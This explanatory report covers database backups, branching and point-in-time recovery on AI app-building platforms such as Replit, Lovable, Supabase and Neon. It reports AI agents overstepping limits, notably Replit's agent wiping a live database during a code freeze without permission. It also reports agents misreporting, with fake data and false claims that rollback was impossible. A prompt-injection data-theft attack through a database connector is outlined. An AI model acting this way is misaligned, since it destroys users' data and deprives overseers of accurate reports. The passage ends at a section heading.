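# Database branching, snapshots and automatic backups on AI app-building platforms

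## Databases, backups and the agents that write to them

On an AI app-building platform, an AI agent writes, runs and publishes an application from a user's instructions. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands and calling services. Most applications keep their information in a database, so the agent usually creates the database too, changes it as the application grows, and sometimes destroys data in it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how agents deleted the live data of an application on the platform Replit in July 2025 and of the company PocketOS in April 2026. In both cases the data was recovered from a layer that the agent could not reach.

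In *Branching as the New Standard for Relational Databases*, Soto (2025) looks forward to software development in which "every failure is reversible". The post appeared on the blog of Neon, a company that hosts databases and sells tools for restoring them to an earlier state. On that view, the sensible policy is to let agents work freely and repair the damage afterwards. But a restore may only limit the loss, in which case somebody still has to decide which data an agent may touch. Choosing between these views requires knowing how databases lose and recover data.

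### Two ways for an agent to reach a database

Replit and Lovable are typical app-building platforms. On both, a user describes an application and an agent builds it. Replit says its agent writes the code, sets up the infrastructure and configures the database. When a user asks Lovable for something that needs storage, such as a booking form, it switches on a built-in backend, which stores information and does work outside the visitor's browser. The backend includes a database that runs on PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source system.

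The company that runs a platform decides which databases the agent can connect to and what it may do there, and these decisions vary considerably. Replit's agent has no way to modify the production database, which serves an application's real users. A Lovable project has a single database, which the published application also uses.

In the other arrangement, which has no such company in the middle, a developer runs a coding agent, such as Cursor or Claude Code, on their own machine, while a provider such as Supabase, Neon or Railway hosts the database. The agent logs in with a password or access token that the developer gave it or that it found in a file. Supabase offers a connector for this, built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking language models to outside services. An agent using the connector can run any database command, change the database's structure and, unless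 the developer limits the connector to one project, pause whole projects. Supabase says the connector acts with the developer's own permissions, and advises developers never to connect it to production data, or to use read-only mode if they must. This is only advice, and the developer has to turn on read-only mode themselves.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team in which three developers had turned off the step requiring a person to approve each of the agent's commands, because the confirmations slowed them down. Their working environments also held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents then ran `DROP TABLE`, the command that deletes a table, on production systems. This did no harm only because both tables were scratch tables that the developers had meant to rebuild. This is one anonymised anecdote, so it cannot show how common such set-ups are.

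App-building platforms often use the same underlying databases as developers who connect an agent directly. Lovable's backend uses Supabase's open-source software, and Replit keeps its production databases on Neon. A platform can add a safeguard for all its users at once, whereas a developer who gives an agent a raw database credential has to remember to configure the safeguards.

### What one command can destroy

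A typical database stores information in tables, where each row is one record and each column is one detail about it. A small online shop might have a `customers` table, which holds each customer's number, name and email address, and an `orders` table, which holds each order's number, customer, total and status. The schema is the database's structure without its contents: the tables, their columns, and the rules between them, such as the rule that every order must belong to an existing customer.

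Suppose the shop starts selling abroad and its orders need a currency. A migration is a set of commands that takes the schema from one version to the next and sometimes changes data too. In this case, it adds a `currency` column and writes "EUR" into all the existing rows. Agents write migrations frequently because new features often need a new place to store data. Lovable saves each migration as a file in the project's code. Together, these files give a full history of the schema, but they don't record the shop's customers and orders, so running them all on an empty server would recreate the tables without that data.

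A single line of SQL can destroy a table's contents. `DROP TABLE orders` removes the table and every row in it, while `TRUNCATE orders` empties the table but keeps it. PostgreSQL will not truncate `customers` alone, because `orders` refers to it. Adding `CASCADE` to the command empties both tables, and PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE* page warns that users can lose data this way without intending to. An agent that mistakenly tried to truncate `customers`, then added `CASCADE` to get past the error, would delete every order as well.

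A missing condition is harder to spot:

```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped' WHERE id = 1007;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped';
```

The first line marks one order as shipped, and the second marks all of them. The database reports success for the second because the command is valid, and the table still has the right number of rows. The owner may learn of the mistake only when customers ask where their parcels are, and by then the table will also contain new, correct orders.

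Databases let users undo changes, but only before committing them. A transaction is a group of commands that takes effect as a whole or not at all. As PostgreSQL's *Transactions* chapter explains, the user opens one with `BEGIN` and ends it with either `COMMIT`, which makes the changes permanent, or `ROLLBACK`, which cancels them. An agent that truncated a table inside an open transaction could still roll that back. Without a `BEGIN`, PostgreSQL treats each statement as its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds, which PostgreSQL's *BEGIN* page calls autocommit mode. `ROLLBACK` can't cancel the statement after that. Commits are permanent by design, because a bank that has handed over cash needs the withdrawal to stay on record even if the computer then crashes, but this also makes mistaken changes permanent.

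App-building platforms also offer a "rollback", which is different from rolling back a database transaction. It returns an application to a state that the platform saved earlier. Because it relies on a saved copy rather than on the transaction, it works even after a commit.

### Logs, copies and what they give back

A database makes commits permanent by recording changes, in order, in a write-ahead log before applying them. If the machine fails halfway through, the database reads the log on restarting and repeats any changes that had not reached the data files. Recovering from a mistake such as a `DROP TABLE` also requires a full backup, a complete copy of the database made earlier, because replaying the whole log would drop the table again. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how an administrator can load the backup, replay the log from there,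 and stop just before the damage. The administrator can choose any moment since the backup, provided that the log is complete from then on.

A snapshot is a read-only saved state of a database at one moment. Restoring it needs no replay, but it can only return the database to that moment. Neon's *Backup & restore* guide suggests taking snapshots before a risky change, or on a daily, weekly or monthly schedule. A branch is a writable copy to work in, which shares its unchanged data with the original database. Because the branch is isolated, an agent can damage it without affecting the original. *BranchBench* (2026), a set of tests for databases that offer branches, notes that users can start a branch from the database's present state or from a past one.

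Recovery point and recovery time measure how well a platform can recover from data loss. The recovery point is the latest moment to which someone can restore the data, and any changes made after it are lost. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the service working again. The contingency planning guide from NIST, the US standards agency, uses the related terms recovery point objective and recovery time objective for the limits an organisation sets in advance, based on how much data loss and downtime it can tolerate.

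Suppose the same shop takes ten orders an hour around the clock and makes one full backup a day, at 02:00. At 16:00 an agent truncates the `orders` table. The owner notices at 16:30, closes the shop and has it running again by 17:15.

| | Daily backup only | Daily backup and log |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery point | 02:00 | just before 16:00 |
| Orders lost from before the mistake | 140 | almost none |
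| Orders from 16:00 to 16:30 | 5, unless someone copies them out first | 5, unless someone copies them out first |
| Recovery time | 75 minutes, 30 of them before anyone noticed | longer, with 14 hours of changes to replay |

Replaying the log recovers the 140 orders, but it takes longer the older the last full copy is. It does not help with the five orders that arrived after the mistake. They come after the `TRUNCATE` in the log, so a replay that reaches them also empties the table again. Someone has to copy them from the damaged database by hand. In September 2026, Replit (2026) introduced the kind of backup shown in the left-hand column, a scheduled backup that creates one full restore point a day for a production database.

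Kaya and colleagues measured how far the ordinary recipes go. They built a synthetic shop and had a script, with no AI model involved, commit 22 typical mistakes against it on four database systems: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Then they followed the vendors' own recovery instructions. Where they had set up the minimum backup that the vendors document, it reversed every loss of the rows they had marked as protected. (On MySQL and MariaDB an extra administrator account, which the mistake had created, outlived the restore.)

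They also gave tasks to live agents on databases with no backup prepared. The share of trials with permanent loss ranged from zero on Apache Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. But in more than half of the trials with a loss, the only thing lost was a spare copy of the orders table, and the experimenters had cleared a MySQL log that might otherwise have helped with recovery. For mistakes of this sort, recovering the rows is close to a solved problem if somebody has prepared for it. The drills also began within ten minutes of the damage, which is sooner than recovery usually starts in practice.

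### Why agents strain the older practice

Much of this technology is decades old and was designed for people to use. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) notes that traditional databases were designed for infrequent schema changes and manual setup. On Neon, which Databricks owns, the way databases are created has changed quickly. Agents created 0.1% of new databases there in October 2023, and two years later they created 80% of new databases and 97% of branches. These figures don't represent databases in general, since Neon hosted Replit's development databases until December 2025.

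Agents strain databases partly because they work fast. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) estimate that a single agent could in theory issue hundreds or thousands of requests a second, though the model they observed working on data questions used only about 13 queries per attempt. Many of those queries were exploratory, which they attribute to a lack of grounding, as the agent starts without knowing what data is there or how it is stored. Recovery is harder when an agent writes as readily as it reads, because it can make a dozen more changes on top of a bad one before anybody looks. Whoever restores the database must then work out which of those changes to keep.

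Agents also mistake one database for another. In the experiments of Kaya and colleagues, the shop had a production area and a staging area for rehearsing changes. On Valkey, a database system that divides its data into numbered compartments, production was in compartment 0, where every connection starts. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that ended in permanent loss, the agent meant to empty staging but emptied production. The layout made this error easy, and the models were small and far weaker than those behind commercial platforms. But a restore cannot begin until someone realises that the wrong database is empty, and an agent that believes it has cleaned up staging is unlikely to notice the mistake. The owner cannot count on a report from the agent either. After at least one in five of the damaging trials, the experimenters had no usable description from the agent of what it had done, usually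 because it had already used up its allotted turns.

An experienced administrator might catch this, but app-building platforms are aimed at people who have never run a database and may not know that important settings exist. Owners who have never heard of a recovery point will probably find out how much of their data they can restore only when they need to restore it. Replit's daily backups start only when the owner selects how long to keep them, and Neon's snapshot schedule is off by default. On Lovable, most of the permissions that govern what the agent may do to the backend default to "Always allow". Removing a Lovable project's database also permanently deletes its backups.

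Platforms and database providers protect data from agents in several ways. Some restrict the agent to a separate development database, used for building and testing, with no access to live data. Point-in-time recovery restores a database to its state at a chosen moment, and checkpoints save an application's code and data together so that both can be restored at once. Cheap database branches give each agent its own copy to work on, with checks on which changes reach the live database. Backups that the agent cannot delete serve as a last resort.

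## Separating development data from live data

Until July 2025, each application on Replit had a single database. Replit's AI agent tested new features on the same database that held visitors' data once the user published the application. That month, the agent wiped a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

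Lemkin began trying out Replit in the second week of July and posted about it on X as he went. He was building an app for the SaaStr community by vibe coding, describing what he wanted while the agent wrote the code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025), Lemkin complained that, before the deletion, the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

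He also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code or the systems behind it. Replit had no mechanism for enforcing a freeze, so he could only instruct the agent to observe it. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's `replit.md`, a file of standing instructions, required the agent to show each proposed change and get explicit permission before making it. SaaStr also counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent had a working connection to the database throughout.

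On 17 or 18 July (reports differ), the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies disappeared. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. In projects like this one, that command usually changes a database's tables to match the definitions in the code, and can drop tables no longer defined there.

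This explanation may be unreliable, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its own actions whether or not the account is correct. It also leaves unclear why the database would have looked empty. Either something else had already emptied it or the agent misread what it saw. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

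The agent then gave Lemkin false information about recovery, replying that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, that it had destroyed every version of this database, and that there were no automatic backups. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Accounts of how he got the data back differ. Fortune reported that he recovered it manually, while heise reported that there was a backup he could import.

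The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback, including that it reverses database changes. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes a reply in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. So a working rollback was available, but for perhaps a day Lemkin believed it wasn't. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

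The sources disagree about whether this was a live business system. Fortune describes a live company database, and SaaStr writes of live business data. heise reports that Lemkin himself said the data was real but the application was a demo. The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for what it considers a quickly made pet project. These accounts can be reconciled. SaaStr says it was still building the app, so the records were probably real, but few people, if any, depended on the application. heise also reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, which is harder to accept because he had spent roughly that long on the whole project, and a successful rollback should have saved most of it.

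### Why the agent could reach the live data

At the time, Replit used one database for previewing an app, testing it and serving its real users. SaaStr admits that nobody there had imagined this. A user who pressed "publish" could reasonably assume that the published app had its own data.

Replit used a single database for development and live data because it made changes simpler, according to *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, Plushcap's summary of a later post by the Replit engineer Joe Thom. When the agent adds a column to a shared database, the published app has that column at once, and nobody has to repeat the change elsewhere. However, a mistaken change also reaches the published app at once.

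Sharing a database also means that recovering old data can delete new data. A rollback on Replit discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including changes to the database. If real customers are using that database, they lose any orders placed since the checkpoint. Lemkin's app may have had no such customers.

### What Replit had planned before the incident

The dates suggest that Replit was already working on separate databases before the Lemkin incident, though some news reports presented them as its response. Digital Watch, for example, said in *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* that the incident prompted the change.

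In March 2025 Replit added a setting for how much history a database kept (Replit, 2025). Plushcap dates Replit's post "Replit: The Safest Place for Vibe Coding" to 15 May. The post launched App History, a timeline of saved versions of an app. According to Plushcap's summary, it also announced separate development and production databases. Six days later, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) described how the feature restored an app's database together with its code. The rollback feature was therefore probably about two months old when Lemkin needed it.

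Replit does not seem to have shipped the separate databases in May, however. In its release notes for that week, Replit lists a security scan, previews of checkpoints and "time travel" through a project's history, but no second database. That came after the deletion:

- On 20 July, Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that Replit had started rolling out separate databases over the weekend.
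- On 21 July, Replit released them in beta for new apps and promised to move existing apps over automatically, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025). Replit's announcement, whose opening appears in PulseAugur's *Replit enhances AI coding with safer deployments and enterprise data integrations*, concedes that apps had until then kept development data and live customer data in one database.
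- On 29 July, Replit published a post that discussed Lemkin's case. It had improved how the agent consults documentation before answering, and it planned a chat-only mode in which users could make plans without the agent changing anything.
- On 1 August, Replit redesigned the screen for managing databases so that users could tell development from production more easily, as Replit's release notes of *August 1, 2025* describe.
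- On 5 December, the new database became the default for all new apps, according to Replit's release notes of *December 05, 2025*.

The incident probably hastened a change that Replit had been preparing since at least May. Three or four days is very little time to design and build a second database for every app on a platform, and heise also reports that Replit's team had already begun the rollout when Masad replied. This conclusion depends partly on a third party's summary of the May post, and "introducing" may have meant only a plan.

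The change also took a while to reach everyone. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user asked why the database holding real users' live data was now labelled "Development Database", with no production database listed. Another user replied that the new label had appeared before the migration. Anyone who took the label literally in that period could have deleted live data, thinking it was test data.

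### How Replit's two databases work now

While a user builds an app, the agent works in the development database. It can create tables there, fill them with test records and delete them.

Replit creates a production database when the user first publishes the app, if the development database contains data. If the development database is still on Neon, the app's owner has to turn on this step in the publishing settings and can copy the development data across. Replit warns that this data may include test accounts and incomplete records.

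The development and production databases each have their own address and password. The app's code reads these from a variable, `DATABASE_URL`, whose value depends on where the code is running. It points to the development database in the user's workspace and the agent's sessions, and to the production database in the published app. The same line of code therefore writes to a different database in each place, without the agent having to switch between them.

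The agent can also query the live production database in read-only mode, according to Replit's release notes of February 13, 2026. It does this through a read replica, a copy that Replit keeps up to date and that accepts no changes, so a `DROP TABLE` command sent there would fail. Lemkin's code freeze lacked this protection, which works whatever the agent has concluded about its instructions. The replica can lag slightly behind production, so the agent may not find an order placed a moment ago.

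Users have more control over the production database than Replit's agent does. The database opens in read-only mode, but a user can turn on "Enable Editing" and change live records by hand. Users can also connect to it from an outside database program. When a user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies the development database's structural changes to production after the user approves them.

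Under this arrangement, the agent's `db:push` would have altered only the development database, and the live records of 1,206 executives would have remained intact. SaaStr draws the same conclusion. Separation would not have enforced the code freeze or stopped the agent from making false claims about rollback, but both failures would have mattered less.

### One database on Lovable, and advice from Supabase

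Lovable lets users try out changes in a draft, a version of the project that they can later accept into the main one. But every draft uses the project's single live database. If a shop owner tested a new checkout page in a draft, the test orders would be saved with the real ones.

Lovable does hold back changes to the database's structure. It adds the tables and columns that a user requests in a draft only when the user accepts the draft, and accepting one never removes or renames anything. Outside drafts, too, Lovable by default refuses to do any of the following:

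- drop or rename a table or column
- change a column's type
- add a required column that has no default value

By default, Lovable avoids database changes that could break the published app. Instead, it adds a new column, copies the data into it and leaves the old column in place. Users can relax this rule so that Lovable asks for approval each time or makes such changes without asking.

These restrictions protect tables better than the rows inside them. An `UPDATE` with a missing condition changes no structure and is not on the list. Lovable's agent writes rows when a user asks it to, for example to load a spreadsheet into a table. Lovable also shows confirmation prompts for deleting rows in the database screen and running destructive commands in the SQL editor, but these catch the mistakes of a person working by hand. Lovable warns that row deletions in the database screen can't be undone.

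The one real advantage of sharing a database is that someone testing a Lovable draft sees how it behaves with actual customers' records, while a Replit user tests with data the agent made up.

Supabase can do less than either platform to keep agents off production data, because it provides the database but usually doesn't control the agent. It can only advise developers. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) recommends using development or staging databases, branches or anonymised data instead.

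Supabase's main concern here is data theft rather than deletion. General Analysis, a security team, showed that an attacker could type instructions into a text field that an app saves in its database. When a developer's agent later read that field, it could follow the instructions, fetch private data and write it where the attacker could see it. This is called prompt injection. Supabase tried wrapping query results in warnings, which reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. It had no reports of a customer losing data to such an attack through its connector.

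An agent in read-only mode can still disclose any private data it can read. The same should apply to Replit's read replica, which prevents the agent from changing live records but still lets it read customers' names and addresses, along with any text a malicious customer has typed.

Supabase also acknowledges that many of the people it is advising have only a production database to connect to. It writes that vibe coders "are developing on production databases". Telling them to keep the agent away from live data is of little use until they have a second database, which Replit gave its users.

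### Where separation fails

Replit separates development data from live data only in databases it manages. A user can instead connect an app to an outside database by saving its address in Secrets, the project's store for passwords and keys. The app may then use that database both in the workspace and after publishing, with no development copy unless the user makes one. The agent can check what is in Secrets, so an outside database with live data is roughly as exposed as Lemkin's was.

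Some users deliberately undo the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a forum user understands the reasons for having two databases but finds them annoying during rapid development and asks for the old way back. One reply suggests pointing the published app at the development database, and another suggests having the agent write a script to push development data into production. With either approach, a mistake in development could reach live data again, and with the first it would do so immediately.

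Other users shared a database without knowing it. Under Replit's older system, copying an app (Replit calls this forking or remixing) also copied its `DATABASE_URL`, so both apps used the same database and changing data in the copy changed it in the original. A user in the thread *Remix an app uses the same database on new app* discovered this after almost ruining a working app. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after it launched the new arrangement. It warned that owners who had not moved their published apps by then risked downtime or permanent data loss.

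Separation also depends on the agent not having the production password. Replit lets users copy the production database's connection string, which includes the password, for use in other programs. If a user pastes the string into the chat to get help with a faulty report, or saves it in a project file, the agent can use it to log in to production directly, and the read replica no longer protects the data. Replit tells users not to paste these strings into chats. Since August 2026, users have also been able to generate new credentials for an eligible production database, according to Replit (2026). This helps only if the owner realises that the agent, or anyone else, has the old ones.

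An agent with the right access can still misunderstand how the databases are separated. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user describes spending eight hours persuading the agent that the app had connected to the wrong production database, and then finding the right one. The agent kept assuming that development and production shared a database, although the project's instruction file explained in detail that they did not. At one point it had been collecting data in the development database, and none of that data would have reached the published app. This is one user's account, and the data survived, but having two databases makes it possible for an agent to do the right work in the wrong one.

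The last set of problems comes from the test data. A shop's development database might contain three invented customers, each with a different email address. If the agent adds a rule that no two customers may share an email address, the development database accepts it, but the production database rejects it because a married couple has two accounts with the same address. Replit lists similar failures, such as adding a required field when existing rows have no value for it, or changing a column's type when an old value can't be converted.

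Unlike a failed change, renaming a column can lose data without a visible error, because a tool that compares two schemas cannot distinguish a renamed column from a deleted one and a new one. When the user publishes, Replit asks whether the column was renamed, and deletes the old column's data unless the user confirms that it was. In the development database, the same mistake would lose only made-up data, which the agent could quickly replace.

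The two databases also differ slightly. Both run PostgreSQL 16, but Replit notes that they have different storage limits and connection behaviour. For example, the production database requires an encrypted connection, which the development database does not support, so code that works in the workspace can fail to connect once it is live.

Replit offers a preview to catch mismatches between test data and real data. The user tests the new version on a temporary copy of the production environment before publishing it. This should catch most mismatches, if the user thinks to test the parts of the app they affect.

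Separating development data from live data is less likely to catch a fault that takes time to appear. The published app must be able to write to the production database, and the agent wrote the app. Suppose the agent adds a monthly clean-up to a shop's app that deletes customers without an order in the past 30 days. The development database contains only customers created that week, so the clean-up finds nobody to delete. A month after publishing, it deletes most of the shop's real customers, and the owner has to recover their records even though the agent never had write access to the live database.

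## Restoring a database to an earlier moment

If an app deletes a shop's real customer records, point-in-time recovery can rebuild the database as it was before the deletion. How much other data the shop owner loses depends on how soon someone notices the deletion and whether the rebuilt database replaces the live one or is kept alongside it.

### How point-in-time recovery works

To restore a database to an earlier moment, the provider needs a full copy of the database's files and every part of the write-ahead log since it began making that copy. PostgreSQL writes the log in files that are normally 16 MB each, and sends each file to an archive once it is full. A quiet database can take hours to fill one, so administrators can set a time limit after which PostgreSQL sends the file anyway. According to Supabase's *Database Backups*, the company uploads the log every two minutes by default.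 If a fault destroyed the server, the database would lose at most about two minutes of changes.

Suppose an administrator wants a database back as it stood at 13:59. On an ordinary PostgreSQL server, the procedure is as follows:

1. Stop the server and, if there is room, set its current files aside. They may include recent log files that have not yet reached the archive.
2. Clear out the damaged files and load the last full copy that finished before 13:59.
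3. Start the server in recovery mode, in which it replays the log from the start of that copy.
4. Stop the replay at 13:59.
5. Inspect the data while keeping ordinary users out. If it is right, open the database. If not, start again.

A full copy can only restore the database to a moment after the copy finished. The server keeps running while it makes the copy, so it may copy one file at 02:00 and another at 02:20, after the data has changed. Replaying the log of changes corrects these mismatches, but only once the replay has passed the end of the copy.

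A restore can stop at a chosen time or, in PostgreSQL, at a marker that the administrator named in advance. Neon also accepts a position in the log, which helps when several changes fall within the same second.

Restoring a nightly backup requires no replay, but loading a large copy is slow with or without it. Adobe's *Backup management* gives restore times of about one hour for a 60 GB database and five hours for one above 200 GB. On Supabase, a project is inaccessible during a restore, and larger databases take longer. Most apps that an agent builds in an afternoon probably have far smaller databases than Adobe's examples.

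According to Neon's *History window*, the service stores a continuous record of all changes and can restore a database to an earlier state without copying all of it. Neon reconstructs the data as it stood at the chosen time, and the customer has no log archive to manage.

Systems also differ in whether a user can reverse a restore. PostgreSQL starts a new "timeline" after each recovery, numbering the new log files separately so that they don't overwrite the old ones. An administrator who went back too far can therefore try again with a later time. Neon saves the pre-restore state as a branch. On Replit, a user who has restored a production database can then go further back but not forward. Since Replit keeps these databases on Neon, the limit seems to come from Replit's product rather than the underlying storage.

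### What an in-place restore discards

Suppose a shop takes 50 orders an hour, day and night. At 14:00, while correcting one customer's address, an agent overwrites every customer's address, and the owner doesn't notice until 20:00.

| Restore in place to | Orders discarded | Of these, placed before the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 13:59, using the log | 300 | almost none |
| 02:00, using the nightly backup | 900 | 600 |

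With the log, the shop keeps the 600 earlier orders but loses another 50 for each hour that the mistake goes unnoticed. If the owner had noticed at 14:10, restoring to 13:59 would have discarded about nine orders, while restoring the nightly backup would still have discarded more than 600.

The advertised precision of a restore therefore matters less than it seems to, because choosing the exact second helps little when the owner discovers the damage six hours later. Those 300 orders were valid. The agent damaged only one column of one table, but repairing it with an in-place restore discards six hours of good data in every other table.

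### Restoring to a side copy

The owner can keep the orders by restoring the old data to a separate database and copying back only what the agent damaged. The live shop stays as it is in the meantime.

First, the owner restores the database as of 13:59 to a separate copy and checks that the addresses there are correct. A second copy, as of 14:01, shows what the agent wrote. The owner then loads the customer numbers and addresses from both copies into the live database, as two temporary tables called `customers_1359` and `customers_1401`, and runs this:

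```
BEGIN;
UPDATE customers AS live
SET address = good.address
FROM customers_1359 AS good, customers_1401 AS bad
WHERE live.id = good.id
  AND live.id = bad.id
  AND live.address = bad.address;
COMMIT;
```

The last condition protects customers who have corrected their own address since the mistake. Their live address no longer matches what the agent wrote, so the command doesn't change it. The command also skips anyone who signed up after 14:01, because they appear in neither copy. All 300 orders remain. The update runs inside a transaction, so the owner can check how many rows it changed before committing, and roll it back if the number looks wrong.

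The same approach works for deleted rows. Prisma, another company that hosts databases, advises customers to restore a backup to a new database and copy the missing rows back, so that they don't overwrite newer data.

Providers differ in how easy they make it to restore a database to an earlier moment. On Lakebase, Databricks' hosted PostgreSQL service, every point-in-time restore creates a separate copy. According to Databricks' *Point-in-time restore*, the original keeps running with its connections intact, and users must manually connect the application to the copy if they want it to use the restored data. Neon lets users create a branch from a past moment. Supabase customers on paid plans can restore into a new project, which adds to their monthly bill.

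A side copy can also cause damage, because it includes any scheduled jobs and outgoing web requests the owner set up inside the database. Supabase warns users to disable these once the copy is complete. Otherwise, the copy of a shop's database might email real customers or rerun the job that deleted their records.

On Replit, both ways of restoring a production database replace the live data, so the owner would first have to connect an outside program and save the current data. They would then restore to 13:59 and put back everything that had changed since. That last step is hard because, although the orders are easy to identify, the owner also needs the stock levels, new customers, refunds and whatever else the app recorded in those six hours. With a side copy, the owner only has to understand what the agent broke.

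A side copy is sometimes not enough to repair the data. If the agent had overwritten prices instead of addresses, customers would have ordered at the wrong prices for six hours, and no earlier copy would contain the correct totals for those orders. The owner would have to recalculate them.

### Restore windows, prices and permissions

A database can be restored to an earlier moment only if the provider still has the history from that time. The table compares how much history each service keeps by default with the most a customer can get.

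| Service | Default | Longest point-in-time window | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, production database | 7 days | 7 days, or 28 on Pro, Teams and Enterprise | counts towards storage |
| Neon | 6 hours on Free, 1 day on paid plans | 6 hours on Free, 7 days on Launch, 30 on Scale | $0.20 per GB a month on paid plans |
| Supabase | daily backups only, kept for 7 to 30 days on paid plans | 28 days | $100 to $400 a month |
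| Databricks Lakebase | 7 days | 30 days | extra storage |

Point-in-time recovery is on by default on Replit, Neon and Lakebase, though Replit and Neon customers can turn it off. Replit also offers cheaper daily backups as an optional supplement, but not on its free plan.

Supabase makes daily backups automatically but sells point-in-time recovery as an add-on. Supabase's *Database Backups* lists it at $100 a month for 7 days of history, $200 for 14 and $400 for 28, and the customer also needs a server larger than the smallest one. Neon charges by the volume of history it stores. A shop that generates 1 GB of changes a day would hold about 7 GB for a week's window, which costs $1.40 a month on top of its plan. Neon's charge would reach $100 only if the shop generated about 70 GB a day. A small shop therefore has much more reason on Supabase than on Neon to settle for daily backups and accept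 losing the 600 morning orders.

In July 2026, Lovable listed restoring backups among the things a user can do in its database screen, but it does not state in its backend and database guides how far back those backups go. Owners can also export the whole database once every 24 hours, up to 5 GB, according to Lovable's *Advanced settings* from the same month. An owner could load an export into another PostgreSQL server as a separate copy, but the copy would be only as recent as the last export they made.

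People who find they cannot restore their data are most often on free plans. Supabase backs up free projects every day but does not list access to those backups for project owners, and it recommends that they export their data regularly. On 28 July 2026, Hamdoun, a user on the free plan, accidentally ran a set-up script on a production project and lost data. Another user suggested upgrading to the Pro plan to get access to the backups. This might work, but Supabase does not officially document it.

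It can be hard to find out what a plan includes, even on a paid service. In July 2026, denseflux wrote on Railway's forum, in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, that backups required a Pro subscription. Railway replied automatically that the cheaper Hobby plan did include backups, but that the company could not restore data after actions by a user or by an agent on the user's behalf. The user responded with a quote from a notice that seemed to restrict backups to other customers. The plan's terms no longer made a difference in this case because nobody had turned backups on.

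Some platforms include recovery in their free plans. Zite, an app-building platform, offers backups on every plan. Before a restore, it shows the user a preview and automatically saves the current database so that the user can undo the restore. The web host Netlify keeps scheduled backups for three days on its free plan and 30 days on Pro.

Companies also differ on who can start a restore. On Replit, anyone who can edit an app can restore its production database, while Netlify allows only the team owner to do so. Replit's rule gets a shop running again sooner when the owner is unavailable, but an in-place restore is destructive, and a hasty one could discard 300 orders to fix a typing error. Replit makes users type the word "restore" before it loads a daily backup. On Supabase or Neon, a program needs only a suitable access token to start a restore, so an agent that holds one could try to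 repair its own mistake this way and lose the day's orders.

### When the restore comes too late, or goes wrong

Neon deletes log records once they are older than the restore window, so lengthening the window after an accident can't bring them back. With the default window of one day, an owner who finds on Monday morning that an agent damaged the data on Saturday can no longer use those records to undo the damage. Neon recommends seven days for production databases because people may not notice an error for several days.

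Even seven days may be too short for damage that an agent causes indirectly. If a monthly clean-up job deletes inactive customers, the people affected rarely visit, so the first complaint might arrive ten days later. By then, neither Replit's default window nor a week of daily backups would reach back far enough, but a 28-day window would. Owners whose apps change data on a schedule should probably choose a window longer than the interval between runs, with extra time to notice a problem.

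Finding the right moment is also difficult. The owner may know only that the addresses were right yesterday, and the agent's account of what it did may be wrong or missing. PostgreSQL's developers expect some trial and error, which is one reason they added timelines. *PostgreSQL Recovery Targets* (Fercot, 2023) recommends reading the log with `pg_waldump`, which prints its contents, to find an accurate recovery target. Few people who build apps by describing them could do this.

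Neon makes it easier to find the right moment by letting users browse past data, or run read-only queries against it, before they restore anything. An owner can check the addresses at the midpoint of the past 24 hours, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and keep halving. This finds the minute of the change in about 11 checks. On an ordinary server, each wrong guess can mean loading the full copy again.

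It is also easy to enter the time in the wrong time zone. Replit uses the user's local time zone, while server logs commonly use UTC. If a log shows the mistake at 12:00 UTC and an owner in Berlin in summer enters 12:00 in Replit, the shop would be restored to two hours before the mistake. That would discard 100 more orders, and Replit can't restore forward again to recover them.

Most restores also cover the whole database, even when only a few rows are damaged. PostgreSQL's procedure restores every database on the server, including unrelated ones, and Lakebase restores all the databases in a branch together. Bubble, a no-code app builder, is an exception. According to Bubble's *Restoring database backups*, a user can restore a single type of data, but linked records may then no longer match. For example, if a shop restored only its customer records to last week's version, this week's orders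 could refer to customer records that no longer exist.

Uploaded files are usually stored outside the database. Supabase's database holds only a description of each file, and restoring an old backup does not bring back files that someone has deleted since. A shop that had deleted its product photos could recover all its product records but not the photos. On Zite, a deleted record's file can stay in storage for as long as an older backup contains that record, which makes recovery more complete but permanently erasing a customer's document harder.

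An owner who has never tried a restore won't know which of these problems apply to them. A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. PostgreSQL deletes or reuses its copy of a log file after the administrator's archiving script reports success. If the file was not actually saved, the log has a gap, and a replay cannot get past it. The administrator may discover this only in an emergency.

Nhost, which hosts databases and other backend services, advises customers to have free disk space equal to about 25% of the database's size before a point-in-time restore. It also recommends trying the restore on a different project first, to check that it works and that the chosen time is right.

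Restoring a database can also weaken its protection against the next mistake. Neon currently doesn't support point-in-time recovery on a new branch restored from a snapshot. Lakebase allows three root branches per project, and each restore creates another, so after two or three restores an owner may have to delete an old root branch before restoring again.

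## Checkpoints that save code and data together

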